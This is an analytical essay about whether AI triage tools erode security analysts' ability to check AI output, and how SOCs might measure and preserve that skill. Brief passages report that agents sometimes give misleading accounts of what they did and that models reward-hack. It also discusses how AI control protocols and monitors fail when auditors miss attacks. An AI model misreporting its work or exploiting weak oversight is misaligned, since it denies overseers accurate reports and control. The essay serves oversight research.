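Surveys reach far more people than fieldwork or interviews, but they record only what people say. The SANS Institute, a company that sells security training, surveyed 444 practitioners and 69 chief information security officers for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026). Analysts were the largest group of respondents, with 86 people, according to the SANS Institute. Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a summary by one of the survey's sponsors, reports that about 79% of security operations centers (SOCs) use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

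The 79% is a poor measure of how many analysts rely on language models, because SOCs used machine learning to spot unusual activity long before ChatGPT. The 36% is more relevant, because people are more likely to lose practice when a tool takes over a fixed step of their daily work than when they consult it now and then. But a defined workflow can specify who checks what, while an analyst who decides on their own to paste a command into a chatbot may not be accountable to anyone.

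A separate SANS survey covered 536 IT and security practitioners and 57 leaders. The share of organisations actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that only 27% of practitioners called their deployment mature. Many teams are therefore at an early stage, and if skills fade over years, surveys in 2026 would be too early to show it.

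The same survey offers some evidence that people do check the AI's work. Two-thirds of practitioners said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. One respondent wrote, "We tend to treat our AI as a digital intern and check its work."

Survey respondents can only report the AI errors they discover. A team that had lost its ability to check would report fewer errors, so a drop in reported errors in future surveys could mean better AI or worse checking. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) lists false alarms among the most common complaints, along with difficulty spotting new threats and confident answers that turn out to be wrong. Analysts discover false alarms much more often than missed attacks,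 so false alarms would feature prominently even if both were equally frequent.

### What workers say about their own skills

Swimlane, a company that sells AI agents for security work, asked more directly about skills in a survey published at the end of September 2026. It surveyed 500 people in security operations, all at organisations that already use AI. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about a quarter said AI had held back their ability to build security skills. Swimlane has no commercial reason to exaggerate this number, but it reflects the workers' own impressions, and people who never learned a skill may not realise they lack it.

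Among those who felt held back, 91% said that AI had made their work more satisfying, compared with 92% of those who said that it had helped them learn. A manager who asks only whether analysts like the tool would therefore not find out which ones feel held back.

More than nine in ten respondents were confident that they could catch an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with Bono's phishing trial, where 46% of the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict accepted it. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can honestly say they could catch such errors and still miss many of them. The pilots in Gillen's study also believed they were highly skilled while flying below the required standard, which suggests that this kind of confidence is a much less reliable measure of skill than a test.

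The respondents were less confident about expanding the use of AI. Their most common concern was that analysts would rely too heavily on its recommendations, slightly ahead of the risk of exposing sensitive data. The practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews also ranked over-reliance first. Perhaps people see over-reliance as more of a danger to their colleagues than to themselves.

In the Swimlane survey, three-quarters of leaders said AI was extensively deployed across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners. Zorz points out that the two groups came from different organisations, so the gap doesn't prove that leaders misjudge their own teams. The gap is still a reason to ask analysts directly, or better, to test them, before accepting a manager's view of how well they check the AI.

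Rapid7 (2026), which sells security monitoring services, presents a survey by the research firm Omdia and names over-reliance and eroding analyst skills among "the real risks". It also reports that 86% of respondents want monitoring services that use AI, a result that favors its own business. The survey is further evidence that the industry takes the worry about skills seriously, but it doesn't measure whether skills are eroding.

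Training companies have the opposite incentive. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats. The figure does not link the shortage to reliance on AI. Teams may lack skills because attackers have improved, employers hired badly or the technology is new.

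### Are junior jobs disappearing?

Fewer analysts may get to learn on the job. Nearly half of Swimlane's respondents expected entry-level jobs to become harder to get, because employers will demand more experience or there will be fewer chances to gain it.

A much-quoted comparison of job advertisements appears to support them. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) counted cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries from October 2025 to March 2026 and compared them with those from the same months a year earlier. The report is by the AI Workforce Consortium, whose eleven member companies include Cisco, Google and Microsoft.

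| Job title | Growth in advertisements | Share of all cybersecurity advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Junior | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| All cybersecurity jobs | 9.5% | 100% |

The number of advertisements with senior titles grew by 65.0% and the number with junior titles by 5.9%, but more than 92% of advertisements had neither. The published shares imply that this majority grew by roughly 5.5% to 7%, depending on which of the two periods the shares describe. Junior jobs therefore grew about as fast as most cybersecurity jobs, while senior jobs grew unusually fast. Junior jobs also did better than in the previous six months, when they shrank by 0.6%.

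AI could have caused the jump in senior titles, if companies now want people who can supervise agents. The share of advertisements that ask for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% over the year. But companies may also want experienced people to respond to attackers, who have begun to use AI agents too. Employers may also use grander titles to attract applicants, and Cisco accepts that a title is "partly a marketing choice". Required years of experience would be a better measure, but only some advertisements state them. Advertisements also don't measure hiring, since a company may advertise a senior job for months because nobody suitable applies.

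The count of junior jobs depends heavily on the definition. *SOC Rebuild Index 2026* (2026), a study by another vendor, D3 Security, classes 6% of roughly 700 SOC job advertisements as entry-level, more than eight times the consortium's 0.7%. The difference may reflect the narrower range of jobs, or the many entry-level positions that don't have "junior" in the title. Two-thirds of the advertisements do not mention AI, and one in nine describes building, running or checking AI-driven security operations. That last figure gives some support both to SANS, which had concluded that the AI-skilled analyst was not yet visible in hiring data, and to D3, which believes the transition is happening now.

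Entry-level hiring also had problems before AI agents could do much triage. *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years Depends on Decisions You Make Now* (Saurabh, 2026), an opinion column, blames automation for a shrinking pool of talent. Its main figure is a fall of about 25% in advertisements for security analysts between 2022 and 2024. For much of that period, companies did not have agents that could investigate an alert, so automated triage can hardly explain most of the fall. But if junior hiring stays weak for other reasons, the effect on the supply of future experts is the same.

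### The case that analysts will learn more

Optimists expect AI to remove the dull part of the job and leave analysts with more of the work that builds expertise, and some field evidence supports them. An analyst at the university SOC said that the companion saved about half the usual time and allowed "going more in depth on the ticket". The three main users estimated their time savings at about 30% to 50%, although one user's recorded times don't clearly show a gain. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) says that Swimlane's report also describes employees spending less time on mundane tasks and more on strategic ones.

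Cisco argues that skill erosion comes from using AI without engaging with its output, and is not an automatic result of using it. It cites a writing experiment in which people who practised with AI put in less effort and still did better later without it. This is consistent with the learning experiments in which students used AI as a tutor. The optimists are also right that the old apprenticeship was inefficient, since analysts lose very little of value when they no longer have to copy addresses between browser tabs.

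However, the same report acknowledges that "the layer AI automates first is the layer where judgment was learned". Harder investigations are good practice for someone who can already do the easy ones. The university analysts who used their spare time to investigate more deeply had learned triage by hand. It is less clear how a recruit would use that time or know where to look.

The time saved also has to go to investigation, but a SOC can instead use it to take on more customers, monitor more systems or employ fewer people. Only about four in ten respondents in the Swimlane survey said their organisation had formally redesigned analysts' roles around higher-value work, and a similar share said duties had shifted without any formal change. Respondents whose roles had been redesigned were happier, but the survey did not test whether they had become better investigators.

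Even successful analysts may move away from checking the AI's work. One security chief quoted by Cisco was pleased that SOC analysts were moving into jobs leading product development. Those are good careers for the analysts, but the SOC still needs someone who can tell when the AI has closed an alert by mistake.

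## Ways to keep and measure checking skill

A SOC can test whether its analysts would notice a wrongly closed alert by planting one and seeing what they do. It needs a test like this to judge any remedy for skill loss, because most of the evidence for the proposed remedies comes from other fields.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors while it works, or reach better decisions with it than either would alone. An analyst may be good at one of these and poor at another, so a test has to measure the skills the SOC relies on.

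### Testing analysts with planted errors

Gan and Gan propose a protocol based on d'. The SOC first specifies which errors analysts must catch and what evidence they would still have if the AI failed. It then tests them on new cases with known answers, some with the AI and some without. Real attacks are too rare to supply enough malicious cases, so testers plant known errors (seeded errors) among cases they have verified. They count false alarms as well as misses, since an analyst who escalated everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

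To test analysts on a case like the accountant's, a tester could write a new impossible-travel alert in which an intruder has set up email forwarding, plus some harmless alerts that look similar. Some analysts would get only the raw records, and others would also get an AI summary that leaves out the forwarding rule and recommends closing the alert. If the first group catches the intruder much more often, the summary is causing automation bias. If both groups usually miss the intruder, they probably lack the skill.

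The tester also scores the AI alone on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's example, staff have a d' of 1.645 without the checker, and the checker alone has a d' of 2.5. The squares of these values, 2.71 and 6.25, add up to 8.96, so staff and checker together should reach a d' of 2.99. If the staff scored only 2.6 with the checker, they would be adding very little to it, either because they notice the same things or because they defer to it. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable if the AI gives only a yes-or-no verdict, because staff can't see how close the decision was.

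Retesting the AI on recent cases can reveal a failure that no one has noticed. If its score falls, attackers may have switched to techniques it doesn't recognise, and the SOC can start retraining people before the damage shows.

Planted errors test only whether analysts catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If a SOC always plants errors involving forwarding rules, it will learn only how well its analysts catch those errors, and the analysts will learn to expect them.

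### How large a test has to be

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 malicious and 100 harmless cases measures the staff's d' of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 1.15 to 2.14. The test is precise enough to show that the staff fall far short of the 2.93 needed to catch 90% of errors.

A gradual decline is much harder to see. The figures below apply the model's loss rate of 15% per period to these staff and assume no practice or training.

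| Periods without practice | d' without AI | Errors caught without AI | Fall in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 50% | n/a |
| 1 | 1.53 | 45% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 22% | 0.79 |

Both the first test and the retest contain random error, so the standard error of the change is about 0.35. For a single analyst, a fall of 0.12 after one period would be too small to detect, and even a fall of 0.49 after five periods could easily be chance. Averaging over ten analysts who lose skill at similar rates cuts the standard error to about 0.11, which is enough to detect the five-period loss but not the one-period loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting the one-period loss, a SOC would need to test about 70 analysts. If a period is a year, a typical team could lose skill for several years before its tests showed it.

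Adding harmless cases improves precision the most. An analyst with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about five false alarms on 100 harmless cases, and raising seven instead of three changes d' by 0.4. With 400 harmless cases, the standard error of d' for one test falls to 0.16.

Time is the main obstacle. At 8 to 20 minutes per alert, 200 alerts would take one analyst 27 to 67 hours. Reported emails are quicker. Analysts in Bono's trial spent about two minutes on each, so 200 would take less than seven hours. A SOC could reasonably test phishing triage every year. For full investigations, it would probably have to give each analyst a few cases and pool the results, which would show how the team is doing but give little information about any one analyst.

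Chance can also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Analysts with the highest first scores were partly lucky, so they will tend to score lower next time even if they have lost no skill. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test into two halves and using one to correct for luck in the other. They also suggest recording how much each analyst practises, to estimate how much practice slows the loss.

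None of this proves that the AI caused a decline. To test whether it did, Gan and Gan propose introducing the tool to teams in random order and using the teams still waiting as a comparison group. They write that no one has yet measured how this kind of skill changes over the long run.

### Planting errors in everyday work

A SOC can spread the test over the year by planting cases in the normal queue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They argue for this and other remedies but do not test them.

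Errors planted this way can reveal automation bias and fatigue under real conditions, which a scheduled exam might not. Planting about 100 wrong verdicts, such as ten for each of ten analysts, would be enough to estimate a team's miss rate to within 10 percentage points. One miss is a poor reason to retrain someone, because an analyst who catches 90% of planted errors still has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten.

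People detect threats better when threats are more common, so analysts could do better on a test with many planted attacks than on real attacks. Planted errors might keep analysts alert, but may also lead them to overrule the AI's correct verdicts or dismiss a real attack as another test.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may game any measure their managers reward. If scores affected pay, analysts would have a reason to warn each other about planted cases. Analysts might be more honest if managers used the scores only to plan training.

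A SOC can also look for warning signs in its own logs, which takes less effort than testing analysts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether analysts spend less time on reviews while approving the same share, or disagree with the AI less often as cases get harder. Such changes may mean that analysts have stopped checking, but faster reviews could also come from experience, so the logs are best used to decide whom to test.

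### Required practice

Nuclear power has the clearest model for combining practice with testing. To stay active, US power reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter in a licensed position, according to eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the online text of the federal rules as of July 2026. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. All operators must also pass a written exam in each requalification programme, which can last up to two years, and an operating test every year. Gan and Gan add that operators in the programme practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

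The rules may change. Slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), listed them for revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the commission proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff.

Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A pilot could meet this requirement without practising the navigation that Casner and colleagues found weakest. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. But in 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did this, and had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient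 without it.

A SOC that only encourages manual work could end up in the same position. It would need to record which alerts each analyst investigated without AI, because job titles and years of service don't show this.

If a SOC copied the reactor minimum and had each analyst triage by hand for 56 hours a quarter, each analyst would handle about 170 to 420 alerts in that time. If AI normally saves 30% to 50% of triage time, as the main users at the university SOC estimated, the practice would add 17 to 28 hours of work per analyst per quarter. In a SOC where an agent does all the triage, it would add nearly 56 hours.

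This practice would mostly teach analysts what harmless alerts look like. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an analyst would see one about every 6 to 15 years. The SOC would have to plant attacks and tell analysts afterwards which ones they missed.

Practising on live alerts could also let attacks through. The staff in Gan and Gan's example catch 50% of errors without the checker and 91% with it. A SOC can reduce this risk by running the AI in the background and revealing its verdict once the analyst has decided.

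Required practice mainly addresses deskilling. It could also help juniors form the skill if someone gives them feedback, but it does little about automation bias, since an analyst who investigates well by hand may still accept a wrong verdict from the assistant. The reactor and airline rules show that regulators consider practice worth the time, but not how much an analyst needs. Gan and Gan argue that the minimum amount of practice should depend on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. The SOC could start by guessing an amount and increase it if test scores fall.

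### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

People are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. A tool can prevent this by hiding its verdict until the analyst has recorded their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI, but Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users may like these systems less.

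Bono's phishing trial had no group that judged first, but its results allow a rough estimate. The estimate uses the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, 119 of them malicious, and assumes the SOC escalates every email that either the analyst or the agent calls malicious.

| | Threats missed | Harmless emails escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst sees the agent's verdict and has the final say | 22 | 133 |
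| Analyst sees the verdict, and either can escalate | 11 | 144 |
| Analyst judges first, and either can escalate | 4 | 324 |

Preventing analysts from overruling the agent's alarms catches half of the threats missed in the first row and adds only 11 false alarms. This change doesn't require analysts to commit to a judgement before seeing the agent's verdict. Requiring that would catch about seven more threats, but would add 180 false alarms and about seven hours of work, plus the time to investigate everything escalated. The benefit also depends on making the first judgement binding, because many analysts would probably withdraw it after seeing the agent's verdict if they could.

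Unlike most methods, pre-commitment could both reduce automation bias and preserve skill, because the analyst still does the investigation. But this also gives up most of the time that AI saves. A SOC could use it on a random tenth of alerts, which would give analysts regular practice and provide a running record of how well they perform without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a lighter version, with questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. In the accountant's case, that question might lead the analyst to check the forwarding rules. But the analyst has to know that forwarding rules matter, and someone who answers the same question fifty times a day may stop thinking about it.

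### Reasons, sources and second reviewers

Many practitioners wanted an AI that shows its reasons and sources, which makes some errors easier to find, such as the web address that the university SOC's companion invented. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased unwarranted trust in the AI. Users rarely engage with every detail, and some treat fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so explanations may make automation bias worse. Bono's trial can't show whether this happens with security analysts, because everyone who saw the agent's verdicts also saw its explanations. Adding a third group that saw only the verdicts would show how many of the missed emails were due to the explanations.

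A list of what the AI did not check might help more than a longer argument for its conclusion. If the summary of the accountant's sign-in ended with "email rules: not examined", the analyst would not have to think to ask about them. The software should build this list from a log of the agent's actions, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. The list would still omit any record that nobody had thought to include.

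Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a second human review for consequential actions. The next table uses the rates in Bono's trial to estimate how much this could help with emails that the agent labeled harmless. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that either reviewer can escalate an email.

| Reviewers | Threats missed | Harmless emails escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One who sees the verdict | 46% | 14% |
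| Two who both see the verdict | 21% | 26% |
| One who sees the verdict and one who doesn't | 8% | 44% |

These are best cases, because two people who read the same persuasive explanation will often make the same mistake. In the labelling experiments with rare targets, pooling more people's judgements did not lower the miss rate. A second reviewer is more likely to catch an error if they have seen neither the AI's verdict nor the first reviewer's. Adding this review roughly doubles the reviewing time, so it suits decisions such as closing an alert on an administrator's account better than routine triage. It reduces the harm from automation bias and individual gaps in skill, but it fails if the whole team has lost the skill.

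### Exercises and tutoring

In an attack exercise, colleagues imitate an intruder and analysts try to detect them. Simulated cases take less work because one person can prepare them for many analysts. Both can give analysts practice with attacks they would otherwise rarely see, and both let the SOC tell them exactly what they missed.

The best evidence for this approach comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Gan and Gan caution that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work. In security, the experiment by Dutt and colleagues also supports practice on sets with many real threats, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether experienced analysts would gain as much.

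Training is a sensible remedy for deskilling and for failure to form skill, but a weak one for automation bias. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also show this bias and that training or instructions had not prevented it. Analysts who do well in attack exercises may therefore still fail to question the AI in their daily work. A SOC could test for this by planting wrong AI verdicts in some of the exercises.

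AI could make it easier to train new analysts. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) recommends ChatGPT's study mode for learning unfamiliar topics and describes a tool that suggests questions to ask during an investigation, such as who has signed in to a computer over the past week. Hubbard, who teaches a SOC course for the SANS Institute, also advises analysts to keep up deep technical skills so they can check the AI's work, but gives no data on how well any of this works. The trial with Turkish mathematics students is better evidence that a tutor that gives only hints can avoid the harm caused by one that gives answers.

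A tool that suggests every question could leave junior analysts unable to think of their own. It might be safer to have them write down which records they want before they see the suggestions, and to withdraw the suggestions gradually. The SOC would then need to test them on new cases without the tool.

An analyst who spent one eight-hour day a month on exercises would handle about 24 to 60 fewer routine alerts. If nobody else handled those alerts, a team of ten would miss a real attack about once every one and a half to three and a half years, assuming one in 10,000 alerts is a real attack. An AI agent or extra staff could cover most of them, so the main loss would be working time.

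## What follows for overseeing more capable AI

Practice and testing can keep analysts good at checking work they could have done themselves. But more capable AI may produce work that even a well-practised expert cannot judge alone, such as an investigation that draws on months of records from thousands of machines. AI safety researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues defined in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The usual proposal is to have AI help people evaluate the work of these systems.

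### Using AI to help people judge AI

In early question-answering experiments, Bowman and colleagues tested whether a model's help could bring non-experts close to expert judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises these experiments.

Much of the later research is about debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. In the accountant's case, one model would argue that the Singapore sign-in was ordinary travel and the other that it was a break-in. The second model wins by finding evidence of an intruder, so it is more likely to mention the email-forwarding rule that a single summary might leave out.

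In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and several alternatives on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

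Debate therefore helped people correct mistakes, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and did not end far above it. A SOC could not rely on a judge who is right 58% of the time. In another experiment, participants answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, and their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). There is therefore little evidence that judges learned something they could use on the next case.

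Debate may also become less useful as AI improves. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight methods in four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate did best in their comparison, but that every method worked less often as the supervised system got stronger. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result. Carro and colleagues credit them with the first evidence that training a model through debate makes it less prone to reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what its developers wanted.

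These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Human ability as a fixed number

Scalable oversight research usually measures how well people judge with a particular kind of help, but seldom examines whether months of that help change how well they judge. Gan and Gan point out that the experiments by Bowman and colleagues take people's ability as given.

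*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the assumption explicit in its analysis of a person who checks a model's claims over several rounds of questions. Its guarantees depend on two error rates that each user of the method has to supply: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

In a simplified example, a false claim survives only if the person makes a mistake in each of three independent checks. At an error rate of 10%, one false claim in 1,000 survives. If a year of relying on the system raises the error rate to 20%, eight in 1,000 survive. The stated guarantee would still be one in 1,000 until someone measured the error rate again.

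The debate experiments cannot show whether this happens, because each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate. People might get better at spotting weak arguments after reading 500 of them. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the judge in a debate assesses the arguments and not the underlying task. An analyst who spent a year judging debates about sign-ins would therefore get very little practice at finding evidence, despite getting plenty at weighing it.

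Research on AI control makes a similar assumption. Control methods are meant to stay safe even if an AI deliberately works against its users. In protocols by Greenblatt and colleagues, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious output, and people audit as much of it as they have time for. Gan and Gan object that these protocols assume an audit always reveals an attack. Suppose the trusted model sends 80% of attacks to the auditors. If the auditors recognise all of them, the protocol catches 80% of attacks, but if they recognise only half, it catches 40% with the same model and audit budget.

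This problem is fairly easy to measure. Researchers who test control methods already write realistic attacks, and Gan and Gan suggest giving those attacks to auditors as seeded errors and repeating the test over time.

### Overseers who lose the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an AI agent has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to them. They also get out of practice, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

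Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to this argument. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Those summaries then make the next review even less careful.

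The loop could easily arise in a SOC. Analysts at the university SOC seem to have accepted all 38 of their AI companion's "harmless" verdicts, and nobody rechecked them. If a vendor trained a triage agent on such approvals, any attack wrongly judged harmless would become an example of a correct verdict. Mitchell and colleagues say developers should train on approvals only if they audit them against an independent measure of oversight quality. A SOC could do this by having an analyst who hasn't seen the verdicts investigate a random sample of the cases.

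One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that overseers fail to adapt. As evidence of decline, Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The Norwegian and Japanese doctors kept their unaided detection rates after long use of AI, so lasting decline is not inevitable. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

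### Too much work to read

Bodkin and colleagues write about companies that use AI to develop better AI. They expect the amount of AI work to overwhelm people there long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

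Outside these companies, Bodkin and colleagues analysed code changes in more than 2,000 AI-related open-source repositories. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

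Bodkin and colleagues take the fall in comments per line as a sign of reduced attention. But with 2.83 times as much code and 36% to 46% as many comments per line, reviewers wrote about 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments in total as before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. It suggests that reviewers put in about as much effort as before but had nearly three times as much code to cover, which supports the argument about volume better than a decline in skill or motivation. Some of the AI-written code may also have needed fewer comments.

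The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

1. Independent auditors, who have access to the company's code and plans, choose a piece of work such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because people seem to have reviewed them very little.
2. The auditors study the work and then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that they have no time to cram.
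3. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can.
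5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team has fixed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its permission to release anything.

The rules forbid punishing individuals for a failed audit, and teams can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to change behaviour. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

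The audits would apply before a model reaches the public. Bodkin and colleagues mention that high-profile incidents in 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that the companies had not publicly deployed. Customers could not have noticed those problems, so early detection depended heavily on the companies.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Random audits are good for detecting a general loss of understanding but poor for finding a single act of sabotage, because 17 audits across 1,000 projects would include the sabotaged one only 1.7% of the time. A team could also understand its work well and still overlook a planted flaw, so audits can supplement seeded errors but can't replace them.

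No AI company has tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They designed the audits for leading AI developers, where they think the overhead is clearly worthwhile, but a SOC could borrow the idea. Auditing individual alerts would be impractical at 10,000 a day. An auditor could instead check whether anyone is really overseeing the triage agent by asking the team to explain, without AI, which records it pulls for an impossible-travel alert, why it treats mobile-carrier addresses as safe, and what kind of attack would get past it.

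### Proofs that no one has to read

Some computer scientists would rather remove the need for people to read AI-written code by using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again. Kleppmann would "much rather have the AI prove to me" that its code is correct than have people review it.

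In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed that this can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are too long for anyone to review, but they don't need human review. They run to 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and to a billion according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

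This could solve the problem of volume for some kinds of work. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that people can define once how to specify a type of task correctly, and that the human effort then stays constant no matter how much code the AI writes.

But people still have to decide what to prove. The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that each program finishes normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs use a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor and of Linux.

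Such a proof would be very useful for the shopping-list function in which an overlong name overwrites memory, because no valid proof could exist until someone fixed the flaw. It would not have helped the students who signed messages with insecure methods. Their programs ran without crashing, so the proof would have succeeded even though the code was unsafe.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point in general terms in *The proof is in the spec*. A checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the world, and as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the specification and model becomes the difficult part. Their employer sells help with that choice, but the point follows from what a proof is. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

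Choosing the right property to prove takes someone who knows how attackers break software, and many of those people learned it by reading and fixing flawed code. Proofs could therefore reduce the practice that teaches people to write good specifications. But a specification is usually much shorter than the code and its proof, so a company can have its best people examine every line of it, which is a better use of their scarce expertise than skimming thousands of code changes.

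Much less can be proved in alert triage. A mathematical proof can't establish whether the accountant really flew to Singapore. But a SOC can set rules for how its agent investigates, for example that it must never close an impossible-travel alert without retrieving the account's email rules. Ordinary software can enforce that rule on every alert. Once someone had realised that forwarding rules matter, this would permanently fix the omission in the accountant's case.

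### Whether a second AI has the same blind spots

A second AI can check the first one's conclusions when they can't be proved. It costs little to run and doesn't tire. In the email-login case, a second agent's arguments led the system to drop a false alarm.

How much a second AI helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks. If two agents each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second agent instead misses half of the attacks the first one misses, 5% get past both. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents which communicate can reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus.

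Carro and colleagues' experiments give some support to this warning. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Diverse panels reversed this pattern. A SOC that wants a second AI opinion should therefore use a different model and have it record its verdict before seeing the first model's. It can then test both models on the same planted attacks to measure how often they miss the same ones.

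### When an attacker chooses the error

Low average overlap between the phishing emails two products miss does not guarantee protection against a deliberate attack. An attacker with access to the same two products could test emails on them until one gets past both. A SOC that measures a 5% overlap on its own test cases may face an overlap close to 100% on the emails such an attacker sends.

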